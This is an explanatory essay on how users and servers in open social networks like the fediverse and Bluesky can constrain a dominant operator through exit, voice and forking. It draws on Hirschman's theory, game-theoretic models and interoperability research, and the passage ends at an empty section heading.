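# Exit, voice and forking in open social networks: when users and servers can constrain a dominant operator

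## Open social networks and the ways to resist a dominant operator

An open social network runs on an open protocol, a set of published rules that let independently run servers and apps exchange accounts, posts and messages. Customers of different email companies can write to each other for the same reason, because the companies follow shared rules. Facebook and X each belong to one company, which decides what may connect to the network. Oshinowo, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing the Politics of Decentralized Social Media Protocols*, distinguish protocols from platforms, two terms people often confuse. A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging data, while a platform is the system where users meet, which may or may not rest on a protocol. The best-known open social networks are the fediverse, a network of servers (including Mastodon's) that communicate over the ActivityPub protocol,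 and Bluesky, a service resembling the old Twitter that runs on the AT Protocol.

An open social network can still have most of its users on one server. In an invented network of 100 people, 90 have accounts on one company's server and 10 use small servers run by volunteers. The servers are interoperable, meaning that all 100 people can follow and reach each other across providers. Yet the company alone writes the moderation rules for its 90 users, chooses their features and decides whether they can keep exchanging posts with the other 10. This makes it the dominant operator, the organisation that hosts most users of an open network or runs a part that most of them depend on. The outside share, the fraction of users whom the dominant operator does not host, is 10 per cent. Someone on the company's server has 10 of their 99 possible contacts elsewhere, while someone on a volunteer's server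 has 90 of 99 with the company.

A company can reach this position without breaking any rule. The usual explanation is the network effect, in which a service becomes more valuable to each user as more of their contacts use it. Frey and Schneider (2020), in *Effective Voice*, observe that almost anyone can start an online community, yet a few very large ones dominate. Interoperability should weaken the network effect, because a newcomer on a volunteer's server can talk to the same 99 people. But Oshinowo and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes re-centralisation to running costs and users' wish for a simple experience.

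An operator can also dominate a network while hosting rather few of its users. Lemmer-Webber (2024), in *How decentralized is Bluesky really?*, gives the example of blogs. Anyone could publish a blog, and readers once followed them through a great variety of feed-reading programs. Then Google Reader drew in much of that audience, Google shut it down, and blogging crumbled as a primary medium. (That is her telling; social networks were growing at the same time and would have taken some of those readers anyway.)

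### How the two protocols divide the work

The World Wide Web Consortium, the web's standards body, made ActivityPub a Recommendation on 23 January 2018 (W3C, 2018). Under it, a server does nearly everything for its users. It stores their accounts and posts, applies its administrator's moderation rules and usually provides a web page or app for reading. Suppose Ana, on one server, follows Ben on another. Ana's server asks Ben's server for his future posts, and each new post then travels directly from his server to hers. Lemmer-Webber, who co-wrote the standard, likens this to letters that go from house to house. If a post concerns users on five servers out of tens of thousands, only those five receive it. However, Kleppmann, Frazee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* that a reply reaches the original poster's server but not necessarily every other server with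 a copy of the post, so two people can open the same thread and see different replies. Administrators also have considerable power, because any of them can block another server and so cut off all contact between the two servers' users.

The AT Protocol splits the same work among separate services. An account host, which the protocol calls a Personal Data Server (PDS), stores a user's account and posts. When Ana follows Ben, her host adds a record to Ana's data and nothing changes in Ben's, so finding out who follows Ben means reading everybody's data. Two other services do this. A relay gathers updates from the account hosts into one stream, and an AppView uses the stream to index posts and build the feeds, threads and counts, which the app only displays. Lemmer-Webber compares this to a post office where everyone drops every letter and somebody acting for each recipient must sort through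 the whole heap. An identity directory, called the PLC directory, records the keys and current host of most accounts. Follows point to a permanent identifier in that directory, so Ana can change hosts and keep her name and followers.

Anyone may run any of these services, but at first one company, Bluesky Social PBC, ran nearly all of them. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) lists the default account hosts and the default relay among the company's operations, and in November 2024 Lemmer-Webber found only one relay and one Twitter-like AppView in practical use. The newsletter *Bluesky Report* has since described several publicly accessible relays and alternative AppViews that work with Bluesky. Bluesky's *Federation Architecture* predicts a few large relays that carry the full network and many smaller ones that carry part of it, because running a relay takes a lot of resources.

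Control of the protocol's rules is partly moving from the company to a standards body. In April 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises the protocols behind email and the web, created a working group for the AT Protocol. According to AT Protocol's *Kicking off the ATP Working Group at the IETF* (2026), the group will cover the format of users' public data, how services synchronise it, and the systems that look up identities. Its charter excludes the schemas of particular applications, such as the definitions of a Bluesky post or follow. The company still controls those definitions and can revise them, so a rival AppView that wants to show Bluesky posts will have to follow them.

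Kleppmann and colleagues, most of them Bluesky staff, acknowledge that a single company operates most of Bluesky's services, but they call the system decentralised because it provides "credible exit", meaning that if the company fails or loses users' trust, others can offer an equivalent service with the same data and protocols. Lemmer-Webber rejects that label because she thinks power is clearly concentrated at the centre, but she considers credible exit a worthy aim. Both sides accept that one company holds the central position and that users are protected by being able to leave, and this agreement matters more than the dispute over the label. For an individual user, credible exit is the ability to leave with identity, data and contacts intact, even if the operator objects. Lemmer-Webber doubts that Bluesky offered this in 2024, because the company held most users' keys.

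### Exit, voice, loyalty and five acts that people confuse

The terms exit, voice and loyalty come from the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1970 that complaints and departures each affect how effective the other is. In *Exit and voice*, Hirschman (2008) describes exit as withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as trying to improve it through communication, and notes that the two can go together. On an open network, exit means leaving the operator for another network or for another provider on the same network. Voice means trying to change the operator's conduct by complaint, protest, negotiation or vote. Loyalty is the attachment that makes someone stay when they could leave, whether they complain or keep silent.

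Frey and Schneider distinguish two kinds of voice. Affective voice, such as an angry post, tries to sway its hearers. Effective voice, such as a vote, binds them, and large platforms offer very little of it. Affective voice can still succeed, and Frey and Schneider cite a revolt on the discussion site Reddit in which moderators acted together and brought down the chief executive. They also warn that some exits do the operator no harm. A user who leaves one community in anger but stays on the platform may even profit the company, which gains a little more information about that user for its advertisers.

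Leaving or forking can mean any of five acts, which the invented network helps to tell apart. If ten of the company's ninety users leave the network for an unconnected service, the company hosts 80 of the remaining 90 people, and the outside share rises from 10 to 11 per cent. If the same ten instead change provider within the network, moving their accounts to volunteers' servers, the company loses just as many users. But it now hosts 80 of 100 people, the outside share doubles to 20 per cent, and the ten can still reach everyone on the network. If the ten people who were already outside the company quit the network instead, the company hosts everyone who remains. Many people stop short of leaving and multi-home, which means keeping active accounts on two or more networks at once. The operator may lose some of their attention, but it keeps their accounts.

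A cut-off, called defederation on the fediverse, is an operator's or server's refusal to exchange content with another. No users change servers, and those who lose their contacts may have had no say. The AT Protocol divides this decision among several parties. According to session notes in FediForum's *AT Protocol* (2026), account hosts decide whom to host, and applications decide what to index and serve. An app can therefore stop showing a host's posts, but the posts stay on the host and remain available to other apps.

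A fork is a rival version that starts from a copy, and its effect depends heavily on what its makers copy. A software fork copies the code. Frey and Schneider note that this takes a single command where code is open, but that persuading people to use the result is a separate problem. Right after a software fork, the company in the example still has its ninety users. A network fork copies the running service, including its users' accounts, posts and connections. In *The Astrosky Ecosystem*, Hunt, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), who run independent astronomy feeds on Bluesky, describe how this would work if the company behind Bluesky became an adversary. Users would move their data to new hosts and continue on a clone of the app. They name two initiatives, Blacksky and Eurosky, that are already preparing for this. Even with their accounts copied, people would still have to get into the habit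 of opening the new app.

### Discipline and how to recognise it

These acts matter to someone who would rather stay because they can discipline the operator, which means changing its conduct in a way that would not have happened without the threat of exit or a fork. Discipline is hard to detect because nobody can observe what the operator would have done without the threat. Users don't have to carry out a threat that works. If the company in the example drops an unpopular rule because it fears losing thirty users, an outsider sees thirty people who stayed, just as on a network where nobody can leave. A mass departure, by contrast, may well mean that the threat failed or that the company never believed it.

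It can also be unclear why a company made a concession. It may have backed down because a regulator wrote to it, because the old policy was expensive, or because its own staff disliked the policy. Sometimes it had planned the change all along. Anyone who claims that users or servers disciplined the company therefore has to answer four questions.

1. What did the operator do? The answer should be a particular act or announced plan, with a date.
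2. What threat existed at that time? It has to come before the change of course, and the operator has to have had some reason to notice it.
3. What changed? A statement of regret is weaker evidence than a change in conduct.
4. What else could explain the change?

The identity directory is a good case for applying the test. Bluesky Social PBC ran it alone. According to Kleppmann and colleagues, the directory's operator cannot forge an entry, because each new version must be signed with the key in the previous one, but it can withhold valid entries or stop answering. The operator could therefore obstruct a user's move to another host. In September 2025, the company backed the creation of an independent Swiss association to run the directory, according to AT Protocol's *Creating an Independent Public Ledger of Credentials (PLC) Directory Organization* (2025). The FediForum notes of April 2026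 describe the association as taking over, with one person from Bluesky on a board of five. If the handover goes through on those terms, the company will have given up real control over the directory.

As for the threat of exit, a few people ran their own account hosts by late 2024, and Lemmer-Webber had publicly listed the directory among the obstacles to leaving. But before her critique appeared, Kleppmann and colleagues had written that the company intended to pass the directory to a consortium of independent operators, so the plainest explanation is that the company followed its existing plan. The plan itself could have been a response to the fear of exit. Bluesky's team uses the phrase "the organization is a future adversary" for designing against what their own company might become, and a promise of that kind presumably attracts users who are tired of lock-in. The evidence here does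 not show whether the company acted from pressure or conviction, so the handover does not pass the test.

Most research on these networks examines the threat of exit rather than the operator's response to it. Formal theory can show when leaving benefits users and why people who would all prefer to move might stay, but not how often those conditions hold. In controlled experiments, researchers put people in such a situation and vary one condition at a time, usually with small groups and small stakes. Technical analysis of a protocol establishes what a user or a rival server can do without the operator's consent, which is an upper limit because many people will never try. Counts of how many users each server hosts show what share are outside the dominant operator. Studies of people who moved can show whether their contacts followed and whether the movers returned. Only case histories record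 what an operator did under pressure, but they have no control group, so they cannot show what the operator would have done in the same dispute if leaving had been impossible.

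## How the threat of leaving gives complaints force

Hirschman's 1970 book begins with an organisation in decline, such as a firm whose product gets worse or a school whose teaching slips. Some people leave and others complain, and managers can learn from either response that something is wrong. Hirschman thought his fellow economists considered only leaving. Milton Friedman, for example, had proposed vouchers so that parents could express their views of a school by moving their child to another. Hirschman objected that parents could do so more directly by telling the school.

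A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could go elsewhere, because a manager who ignores that customer may lose a sale. Hirschman made this point most plainly in later work, writing that the threat of exit by an important customer or group "may powerfully reinforce their voice". In the book he worried more that exit would weaken voice. He compared the two to a hydraulic system, in which pressure that escapes through one outlet can no longer drive the other. If the parents who care most about teaching move their children to private schools, the public school loses the people who would have pushed it to improve, and its officials may welcome having fewer complaints.

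Hirschman used the term "lazy monopoly" for an organisation that is comfortable because its few competitors take away its most demanding customers. Without competitors, those customers would have to stay and complain, so a little competition can leave the remaining customers worse off than none. He concluded that exit should be possible, but not too easy or attractive at the first sign of decline. Loyalty helps because attached members put off leaving and complain in the meantime.

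Parents who leave a school stop going to its meetings, but people who leave a server in an open network can still reach the users who stay. Suppose the ten most persistent critics among the company's 90 users move to the volunteers' servers. The 80 who remain complain less than those ten did, but the ten can still criticise the company in front of all of them. The critics have lost only the ability to threaten to leave.

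### A game between one user and one operator

Hirschman never specified how easy exit has to be before it weakens voice instead of strengthening it. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, turned his argument into a game between a citizen and a government, and the same game fits a user and an operator. The operator has already made a change that transfers a benefit worth 1 from the user to the operator, say by filling the user's feed with adverts. The user can leave, put up with the change in silence, or complain. If the user complains, the operator either reverses the change or ignores the complaint, and a user who is ignored then decides whether to leave or stay.

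E is what leaving is worth to the user, on a scale where silently putting up with the change is worth 0. L is what the operator gains from keeping the user, and c is the time and trouble complaining takes the user. Clark and colleagues assume L and c are both above 0.

| Outcome | User gets | Operator gets |
|---|---|---|
| User leaves at once | E | 1 |
| User stays and keeps silent | 0 | 1 + L |
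| User complains, operator reverses the change | 1 − c | L |
| User complains, operator ignores it, user leaves | E − c | 1 |
| User complains, operator ignores it, user stays | −c | 1 + L |

Solving such a game starts with the last move. A user whose complaint has failed will leave only if E is above 0, and the operator knows this when it decides how to respond. Suppose L is 1.5, complaining lowers the user's payoff by 0.3, and leaving is worth 0.2 to the user. The operator concedes because it gets 1.5 by doing so and only 1 by refusing, since the user would then leave. The user can foresee this, so they complain and end up with 0.7.

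Now suppose leaving is worth −0.3, perhaps because the user's friends are all on the company's server and the alternatives are unpleasant to use. This user will stay whatever happens. The operator gets 2.5 by refusing and 1.5 by conceding, so it refuses, and a user who foresees the refusal will not bother to complain. The operator values the two users equally and treats them differently only because one of them would leave if refused.

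For a user's threat to leave to work, the operator must also value keeping that user enough to concede. If L were 0.6, the operator would get 1 by refusing and 0.6 by conceding, so it would let the first user go. Clark and colleagues call a government with L above 1 dependent and any other autonomous. Hirschman had reported the common view that lost revenue focuses managers' attention, but Clark and colleagues object that this view takes the firm's dependence on its customers for granted. The lazy monopoly is an even harder case than their autonomous government, because an operator that is glad to see its critics go has a negative L, which their assumptions exclude.

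Users also stop complaining when leaving is very attractive, as Hirschman feared. If leaving is worth 0.8, the user does better by leaving at once than by complaining and winning, which would bring only 0.7. The operator then loses someone it would have conceded to. Clark and colleagues see the same waste when wealthy parents pay for a private school although they could have forced the public one to reform. With these numbers, a user complains only if leaving is worth more than 0 and no more than 0.7. If leaving is worth 0 or less, complaints have no force.

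"Credible" has two meanings here. In the game, a user has a credible exit threat if leaving would beat staying. In Bluesky's sense, a protocol offers credible exit if users can leave with their data and contacts intact. That raises E, but E can remain negative if the other providers are slow or badly moderated. A user who is fed up enough may have a credible threat even without portable data.

### What silence and complaint tell an operator

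Clark and colleagues add an earlier move, in which the government decides whether to make the harmful change. If the government depends on the citizen, and leaving is worth something to the citizen but less than the original benefit, it doesn't make the change, because it would then have to reverse it or lose the citizen. In this version, even the user for whom leaving is worth 0.8 keeps the benefit without having to complain. An autonomous government makes the change regardless.

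The most powerful users may therefore be as quiet as the powerless. Clark and colleagues illustrate the silence of the powerless with East Germany, whose citizens seemed loyal for decades after the Berlin Wall closed their way out. When Hungary opened its border with Austria in May 1989, East Germans could leave again, and crowds were soon protesting in Leipzig and East Berlin. The regime gave way because it had always depended on its citizens, though it had been able to ignore them while they could not leave. One case cannot prove the model, and much else was changing in eastern Europe that year, but it shows that an observer can be badly wrong to assume that quiet users are content or that an unresponsive operator doesn't need its users.

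Operators seldom know which users would actually leave, and this helps users who would not. In a version of the game with that uncertainty, Clark and colleagues find that a citizen with no credible threat to leave can win a concession by complaining, if the government thinks the citizen is likely enough to leave. With the payoffs in the table, the government must put that probability above 1/L, which is two in three when L is 1.5. Users who are bluffing lose this advantage if they reveal it, and those who repeatedly announce their departure but keep posting probably have.

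Users find it harder to bluff about leaving when complaining takes little effort. Frey and Schneider point out that a consumer protest in Hirschman's day could require a letter-writing campaign or a national boycott, whereas a single post can now reach a company and a large audience. In a 1980 essay with the same title as his book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman wrote that he had underrated voice, partly because the effort it takes can turn into a benefit. People sometimes like taking part. But if complaining is easy or even enjoyable, many people will do it with no thought of leaving, so the number of angry posts is a poor guide to how many users the operator stands to lose.

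### From one user to many

An operator usually changes a rule for everyone at once. As an illustration that goes beyond Clark and colleagues' article, suppose that it takes 1 from each user, values each user's staying at L, and must reverse the change for all or for none. If it refuses, a fraction f of the users will leave. Conceding is worth L per user. Refusing is worth 1 + (1 − f)L, because the operator keeps what it took and loses the value of those who go. Conceding pays only when

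f × L > 1.

When L is 1.5, more than two-thirds of the users must be ready to leave, which is more than 60 people for the company with 90 users. If only 2 per cent would leave, L has to be above 50.

A small group can still restrain the operator if L is large. L is the value of keeping a user divided by what the operator gains per user from the change. Suppose each user brings in 10 dollars a year. If a new kind of advert would add 10 cents per user, L is 100, and the threat of losing 2 per cent of users is enough to stop it. If the advert would add 2 dollars, L is 5, and more than a fifth of users must be ready to leave. A bigger imposition would presumably drive out more people, which partly offsets the higher threshold. Even so, the threat of a small exit can stop minor changes but fail to stop the ones that bring in the most money.

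The calculation is crude. It lets the operator keep its gain even from people who have left, which is wrong for adverts. If the gain leaves with them, the condition becomes f × (1 + L) > 1, and a 2 per cent exit matters once L is above 49, so this hardly affects the result. The assumption that all users are worth the same matters much more. Two people in a hundred may write most of what the other 98 come to read, and the operator would give up a great deal to keep them. Their departure would also make the service worse for the rest, some of whom might follow. (Whether people can manage to leave together is a problem of its own.)

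But an operator that depends on a few users can also satisfy only those few. It could exempt only the two popular accounts from the adverts. Clark and colleagues describe something similar in Mexico between 1876 and 1929, when governments looked after the industries whose skilled people could take their abilities elsewhere and preyed on the general population. The ability to leave protects the users who have it, and it protects others only if the operator cannot tell the two groups apart or cannot treat them differently.

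### Does the threat of a fork carry over from code?

Open-source software, whose code anyone may copy and change, has long had its own version of this argument. In *Social and Political Infrastructure*, a chapter of his handbook on running such projects, Karl Fogel maintains that they have no true dictators, even where people jokingly give the leader that title, because anyone can take the code and start a rival project, or fork. He compares the leader to a ruler whose subjects could copy her entire territory and move to the copy whenever they liked. A leader who made bad decisions would face a revolt and then a fork, but it rarely gets that far, "because the dictator compromises first". Contributors compromise too, since a fork usually hurts both sides.

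In the terms of the game, contributors can leave easily and the leader depends on them, so the leader treats them well. This account is plausible and comes from someone who knows such projects well. The rarity of forks is only weak evidence for it, because forks would also be rare if the people who start them could seldom persuade others to join. Each explanation could be true of some projects.

The comparison with a territory fits code much better than a hosted network. A copy of a text editor immediately works as well as the original, but a software fork of a social network starts without any users. Even the makers of a network fork must keep paying for computers and moderators, while a copied code repository costs next to nothing to keep.

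The people who can fork a social network's code also matter less to its operator than developers do to the leader of a software project. If four of a project's ten developers threaten to leave and start a rival, f is 0.4, so the leader should concede if L is above 2.5. It may well be, because those four write much of the software. If four equally able engineers fork a social network, it loses only four users out of perhaps millions, unless others follow. Their skill makes the fork possible, but the operator's income depends on the other users, who may never have heard of them.

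Fogel's argument also applies to one part of an open network, the software that many independent servers run. A fediverse administrator who dislikes the direction of that software can install a forked version, which moves all her users to the fork without their having to do anything or losing their accounts and contacts. The developers therefore have reason to fear her departure, much as Fogel's leaders fear their contributors'. But this threat restrains only the developers, who may not be the dominant operator. In the network of 100 people, the volunteers can choose the software on their own servers but not on the company's, where the other 90 users are. To threaten the company, they would need a network fork, which some communities on the chat network IRC and the blockchain-based network Steem have carried out.

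### Power over decisions for people who stay

If Clark and colleagues are right, people who would be worse off leaving can influence an operator only by bluffing. Voice also depends on exit for its power in Gehlbach's earlier *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (2006), where members who take on the burden of gaining a say in policy receive a share of what everyone saves when nobody leaves.

*Taking Voice Seriously*, a reflection on fifty years of Hirschman's book, disputes this. Its main objection is that Clark and colleagues take people's ability to organise as given, although people often organise because they are trapped. A ruler who multiplies the price of water by five can expect an uprising because nobody can do without water. Protest also shows a ruler how much people will bear. If he does not know this in advance, he can raise the price in steps and stop at the first unrest, long before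 anyone is strong enough to overthrow him. On this view, rulers respond when exit is very easy or impossible. They respond least in between, where leaving is too hard to be a ready threat but the possibility of it still weakens people's will to organise.

The essay derives that middle zone by argument and calls for experiments to test it. If it exists, many social networks are probably in it, because people can leave them but lose something by doing so. A protocol that made leaving only slightly easier could then weaken protest without giving anyone a usable threat. Clark and colleagues' game is more encouraging, because any improvement that lifts a user's E above 0 gives that user leverage over a dependent operator. For social networks, the essay's information argument is the stronger one. An operator often does not know that a change will annoy people and does not want to annoy them for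 no gain, so it may reverse an unprofitable mistake after hearing complaints from users who would never have left.

An operator that knows what its users want may still refuse. For such cases, Frey and Schneider want users to have effective voice, a formal and binding say in decisions. In the game, a binding vote removes the operator's choice between conceding and refusing. The user for whom leaving is worth −0.3 then gets 0.7 if the vote goes their way, as much as the user who could credibly threaten to leave.

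Frey and Schneider doubt that exit can give complaints force, because although a user can leave an online group with one click, escaping the company behind it can take over their life. When the sociologist Janet Vertesi tried to keep large technology firms from learning that she was pregnant, she had to disrupt relationships, reorganise her digital life and eventually build her own phone. Frey and Schneider don't think expression is enough either. Buttons for liking a post or muting an account let people adjust what they see and may relieve some of their frustration, but they don't change the rules. Administrators can still remove users without a hearing, and users have no procedure for removing an administrator.

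Their remedies include rules that bind administrators, elections for moderators, and petitions that take effect at a known threshold. In Madrid, the city council must consider any proposal that 1 per cent of the population supports on the platform CONSUL. Even a community that can fork may want such procedures. The developers of the Python programming language worked for decades under a "benevolent dictator". When they needed a replacement, they chose an elected board by referendum. Fogel agrees that a project cannot settle every decision by asking who might fork, because that would be exhausting.

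A vote can do little to constrain an operator that sets its terms. In 2009 Facebook let users vote on a change to its policies and promised to treat the result as binding if 30 per cent of active users, about 60 million people, took part. Some 600,000 voted, a turnout of 0.3 per cent, which left the company free to ignore the result. Frey and Schneider leave open whether users were lazy, unaware, bored by terms of service or unhappy with both options.

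A harder problem for their proposal is why an operator would give up power at all. Frey and Schneider cite historical work finding that rulers felt little pressure to share power where their subjects had no real way to leave. But Clark and colleagues offer a reason for a ruler to share it early. Citizens who can leave today know that the government may need them less in future, so they doubt its promises and may withdraw their money. A government that wants them to stay can reassure them by accepting institutions that will bind it later. A young social network is in much the same position, because it needs users who can still easily go elsewhere and who have reason to ask what will happen once it has grown. Bluesky's plan to hand over its identity directory could be an example of such a commitment. If this reasoning holds, users should bargain for binding rights while a network is still competing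 for them, because they will need those rights most once leaving is too hard to be a credible threat.

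## Why users who would all gain by moving may stay

In Clark and colleagues' game, leaving is worth a fixed amount to each user, but on a social network the value of leaving depends on what everyone else does, because a service is of little use to someone whose contacts are elsewhere. All the users of a service can therefore prefer a rival and still stay.

Suppose a user values the old service at the share of their contacts who are on it. The rival has better features, so the user values it at 1.2 times the share of their contacts there. The time and trouble of moving reduce the user's gain by 0.1. Users of one service cannot reach users of the other.

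| Share of contacts who move | User stays | User moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| All | 0.00 | 1.10 |

A user gains by moving only if more than half of their contacts move too. If everyone moved, each user's payoff would rise from 1 to 1.1. But a user who moves alone gets −0.1, so anyone who expects the others to stay should also stay.

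Full interoperability removes the problem because users can reach all their contacts from either service. A user then gets 1.1 by moving and 1 by staying, whatever the others do. Someone who changes account host on the AT Protocol is in roughly this position, as long as the dominant operator keeps exchanging posts with the new host.

Partial interoperability helps much less. If a contact on the other service is worth half as much as one on the same service, the share of a user's contacts who must move before the user gains by following them falls only from 50 to about 45 per cent. If such a contact is worth 80 per cent as much, the share is still about a third. A user gains by moving alone only if such a contact is worth more than about 92 per cent as much.

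### Not knowing who would follow

The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked in 1985 whether users could get stuck on an inferior standard. They found that users do not get stuck if they choose one after another and everyone knows that everyone prefers the new standard. Biglaiser, Crémer and Veiga (2021) explain this in *Should I stay or should I go?* by reasoning backward from the last user, who will switch if all the others have. The second-to-last user can predict this and so will also switch if everyone earlier has. The same reasoning applies to each earlier user, so the first user switches and the rest follow.

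The argument fails when people are unsure what others want. Suppose Ana and Ben are each other's only contact, and Ana has to choose first. If she knows that Ben prefers the rival, she moves, he follows and she gets 1.1. But if Ben might dislike the rival enough to stay behind, she risks ending up with −0.1, and she should move only if she is more than about 92 per cent sure he will follow. If she is less sure, both stay, even if Ben is as keen to move as she is, and both are then worse off than if they had moved. Farrell and Saloner called this excess inertia. It is less likely when the rival is much better. If the rival were worth 2 instead of 1.2, Ana would need to be only 55 per cent sure.

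A user who would be happy on the rival even alone can start a migration when everyone else is waiting for others to move. Suppose one of ten friends would move unprompted, another would move once one friend had gone, another once two had, and so on up to nine. The first departure leads to the other nine. If the first person also waits for one friend to go, nobody moves, although the group's preferences have hardly changed. Migrations are therefore hard to predict from surveys of how many users are unhappy. In such a chain, people may also follow their contacts to a service they like less.

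### Why an exit that stays open can keep users in place

In Farrell and Saloner's 1985 model, each user had one chance to switch. People on a social network can usually leave next month if they don't leave today, and Biglaiser and colleagues found that being able to wait changes the result. *Migration between Platforms* (Biglaiser, Crémer and Veiga, 2020), an earlier version of their work, compares users to pedestrians beside a street with slow traffic. They could safely cross together, but each would prefer the others to step into the road first.

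Their model works as follows.

1. Everyone starts on the incumbent service. Users are identical, and in the cases of interest all would be better off if everyone were on the rival.
2. Each user gets chances to move at random times, perhaps on seeing an advert or hearing about the rival from a friend. The user can take a chance or wait for another.
3. At every moment, each service is worth more the more users it has. Users care about the total value they receive over time. Moving is free, and no single user is important enough to influence the rest.
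4. Each user expects all the others to take every chance they get. If waiting is still better under these hopeful beliefs, no migration can happen.

A user who refuses their only chance to move stays on the incumbent for good while everyone else leaves. If there are repeated chances, a user who refuses one can enjoy the incumbent's full network for a while and move later. Repeated chances therefore never make migration easier, and they can prevent it.

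The effect can be large. Suppose the incumbent and the rival are worth 1 and 1.2 times their share of users, as in the first example, but there is no cost of moving and users care about the future almost as much as the present. The formulas of Biglaiser and colleagues imply that users can all migrate if chances to move reach everyone on the incumbent at a constant rate, as adverts might. But if chances come mostly by word of mouth from people who have already moved, with that source ten times as strong as advertising, early movers would wait a long time for others to join them. Nobody would then move unless the rival were worth about 2.15 times its share of users. If those same users had one chance each and expected the others to take theirs, they would all move to the rival worth 1.2.

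In an extreme version, users can move whenever they like once they have heard of the rival. Each waits until the two services are equally good, which in this example happens when 45 per cent of users have moved. Because everyone waits, the share never reaches 45 per cent. Migration then happens only if an empty rival is better than a full incumbent. Biglaiser and colleagues rule out the possibility that users who have heard of the rival all move together on a later date, so their result does not cover people who can agree on a day and trust each other to keep to it. Experimenters have tested how well groups manage this.

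More frequent chances to move favour the incumbent only if the extra chances come after a user's first, because the user then loses little by turning the first one down. If the whole process speeds up, including first chances, patient users behave as before. The next chance comes sooner, but the rival also gains users sooner, and the two effects cancel out.

Users with a permanent right to leave with their data can always leave later, so they have less reason to go early when moving would cut them off from their contacts, as joining an unconnected network would. They may still be better off with this right, because the model leaves out the difficulty of moving, which portable data reduces. The result does not apply to users who change host and can still reach everybody, because they gain nothing by waiting for others to move.

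Waiting becomes risky if the operator could close the exit. Suppose a user who moves early loses 0.3 units of benefit from missing contacts until others arrive, while a user who gets shut in eventually loses 2. If others are going to move, the user is better off moving now when the chance of closure in the meantime is above 15 per cent. Biglaiser and colleagues find a similar effect when the rival can take almost all the users, but not every one. The limit makes the rival less valuable, but the fear of being left behind makes users more willing to move.

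An operator that gives a month's notice before ending data exports could therefore set off the departure it wanted to prevent. It would be safer for the operator to end exports without warning, or to convince users that exports will always be available. These points go beyond the model, in which the companies do nothing. A deadline can also lead people to move for bad reasons. Patient users with one last chance to leave would go even to a rival worth 0.8 if each expected everyone else to go.

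### Who hears first and who goes first

Biglaiser and colleagues apply the difference between adverts and word of mouth to GitHub, a site where 28 million programmers shared code. Microsoft bought GitHub in 2018 for 7.5 billion dollars, and the European Commission approved the purchase partly because it thought developers would leave if Microsoft made the site worse. Programmers probably learn about alternatives from news sites and forums that reach many of them at once, and in the model this makes an incumbent easier to leave. The explanation is plausible but untested, and Biglaiser and colleagues know of no statistical estimate of how large incumbents' advantages are or what determines them.

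Biglaiser and colleagues also consider users with different tastes. Suppose a service's value to a user is its share of all users plus the user's rating of its features, which can be negative. If 40 per cent of users rate the rival's features at +0.5 and the rest rate them at −0.2, the eager users move first. The reluctant ones start to follow when 20 per cent of all users have gone, because they expect the rest to go as well. If the ratings are +0.7 and −0.5, the eager users leave and the reluctant ones never do, so the network splits. Biglaiser and colleagues think Facebook overtook Myspace by starting with an eager group, students at elite American universities. They suggest that Google+, which Google launched in 2011, promoted heavily and closed in 2019, failed partly because Facebook's users had fairly similar tastes, which strengthened Facebook's position. The model does not capture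 that some people need to see only one contact move before they follow, while others need to see several.

Users can also avoid the choice by multi-homing, which means opening an account on the rival and keeping the old one. In the first example, someone who does this loses only the 0.1 of effort if nobody follows, instead of 1.1. Biglaiser and colleagues find that multi-homing makes migration more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Under some further assumptions, early movers keep both accounts until enough people have joined the rival, and then they all drop the old one.

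### When interoperability protects the incumbent

If second accounts help a rival grow, anything that makes them unnecessary could help the incumbent. Bourreau and Krämer (2023), in *Interoperability in Digital Markets*, show that partial interoperability can have this effect. In their model, a better service competes with an established one for a new group of users in each period. Newcomers choose one service or pay extra to use both, and keep that choice for the next period. A regulator decides how many of the incumbent's features must work across the two services.

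A second account on the rival service gives a user better contact with people who are only there, and it lets people who use both services talk to each other with the rival's better features. Interoperability reduces the first benefit, because the incumbent's users can already reach the rival's users fairly well. Fewer people then open a second account, which reduces the second benefit for everyone else. If the number of people with second accounts falls below a critical level, it drops to zero.

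In Bourreau and Krämer's numerical example, 90 per cent of existing users are only on the incumbent, 5 per cent are only on the rival and 5 per cent use both. A second account costs 0.1. For a rival whose features are 30 per cent better, their formulas give these results:

| Incumbent's features that work across services | Newcomers who use both at first | Service that has all the users in the end |
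|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | Rival |
| 80% | 0% | Incumbent |
| 99% | 0% | Rival |

With no interoperability, people who use both services build up the rival until newcomers no longer need the incumbent. At 80 per cent interoperability, newcomers are content to join the incumbent and reach the rival's few users from there, and the rival dies out as those users leave. At 99 per cent, the incumbent's size hardly matters, so newcomers choose the better service.

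Bourreau and Krämer find that partial interoperability harms only rivals that are close to attracting a critical number of second accounts. It often makes no difference, because the rival is either good enough to win anyway or not good enough to win at all. The harm also depends on second accounts being easy to keep, and interoperability helps the rival when they are hard to keep. The model assumes that newcomers think only about the current period, that they settle on the incumbent whenever either service could win, and that neither company responds by changing its features or prices.

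Messaging apps provide some evidence. In a 2021 German survey, 73 per cent of people who used such apps used more than one. Since March 2024, European law has required Meta to let other messaging services connect to WhatsApp if they ask. *Horizontal Interoperability of Social Networking Services* (Bourreau and Krämer, 2026) reports that only two small newcomers, BirdyChat and Haiket, had done so. Signal and Threema, the established apps that the theory predicts will refuse, had both said they would not connect. But they cited security and privacy, and many users like to keep their apps separate, so the refusals are weak evidence for the theory.

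Bourreau and Krämer conclude that the European Union should not extend the requirement to social networks. Amazon, Apple, Google and several regulators were among the project's supporters, though the authors state that the views are their own. *Mandated interoperability in digital markets*, a discussion paper by the British communications regulator Ofcom, makes the milder point that a market may stay open to new rivals even without interoperability if people can easily use several services at once (multi-homing).

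On an open protocol, unlike a closed service that is required to interoperate, hosts and apps share a common set of features from the start. The 99 per cent row is therefore the closer comparison, and interoperability should make it easier to leave the dominant operator. But that operator can keep adding features that work only in its own app. If enough of what people value moves into those features, the 80 per cent row becomes the closer comparison, even though nobody has been cut off. Few people would then bother to open an account with another provider, because they could still reach its users without one.

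### Why well-connected users may lose their special treatment

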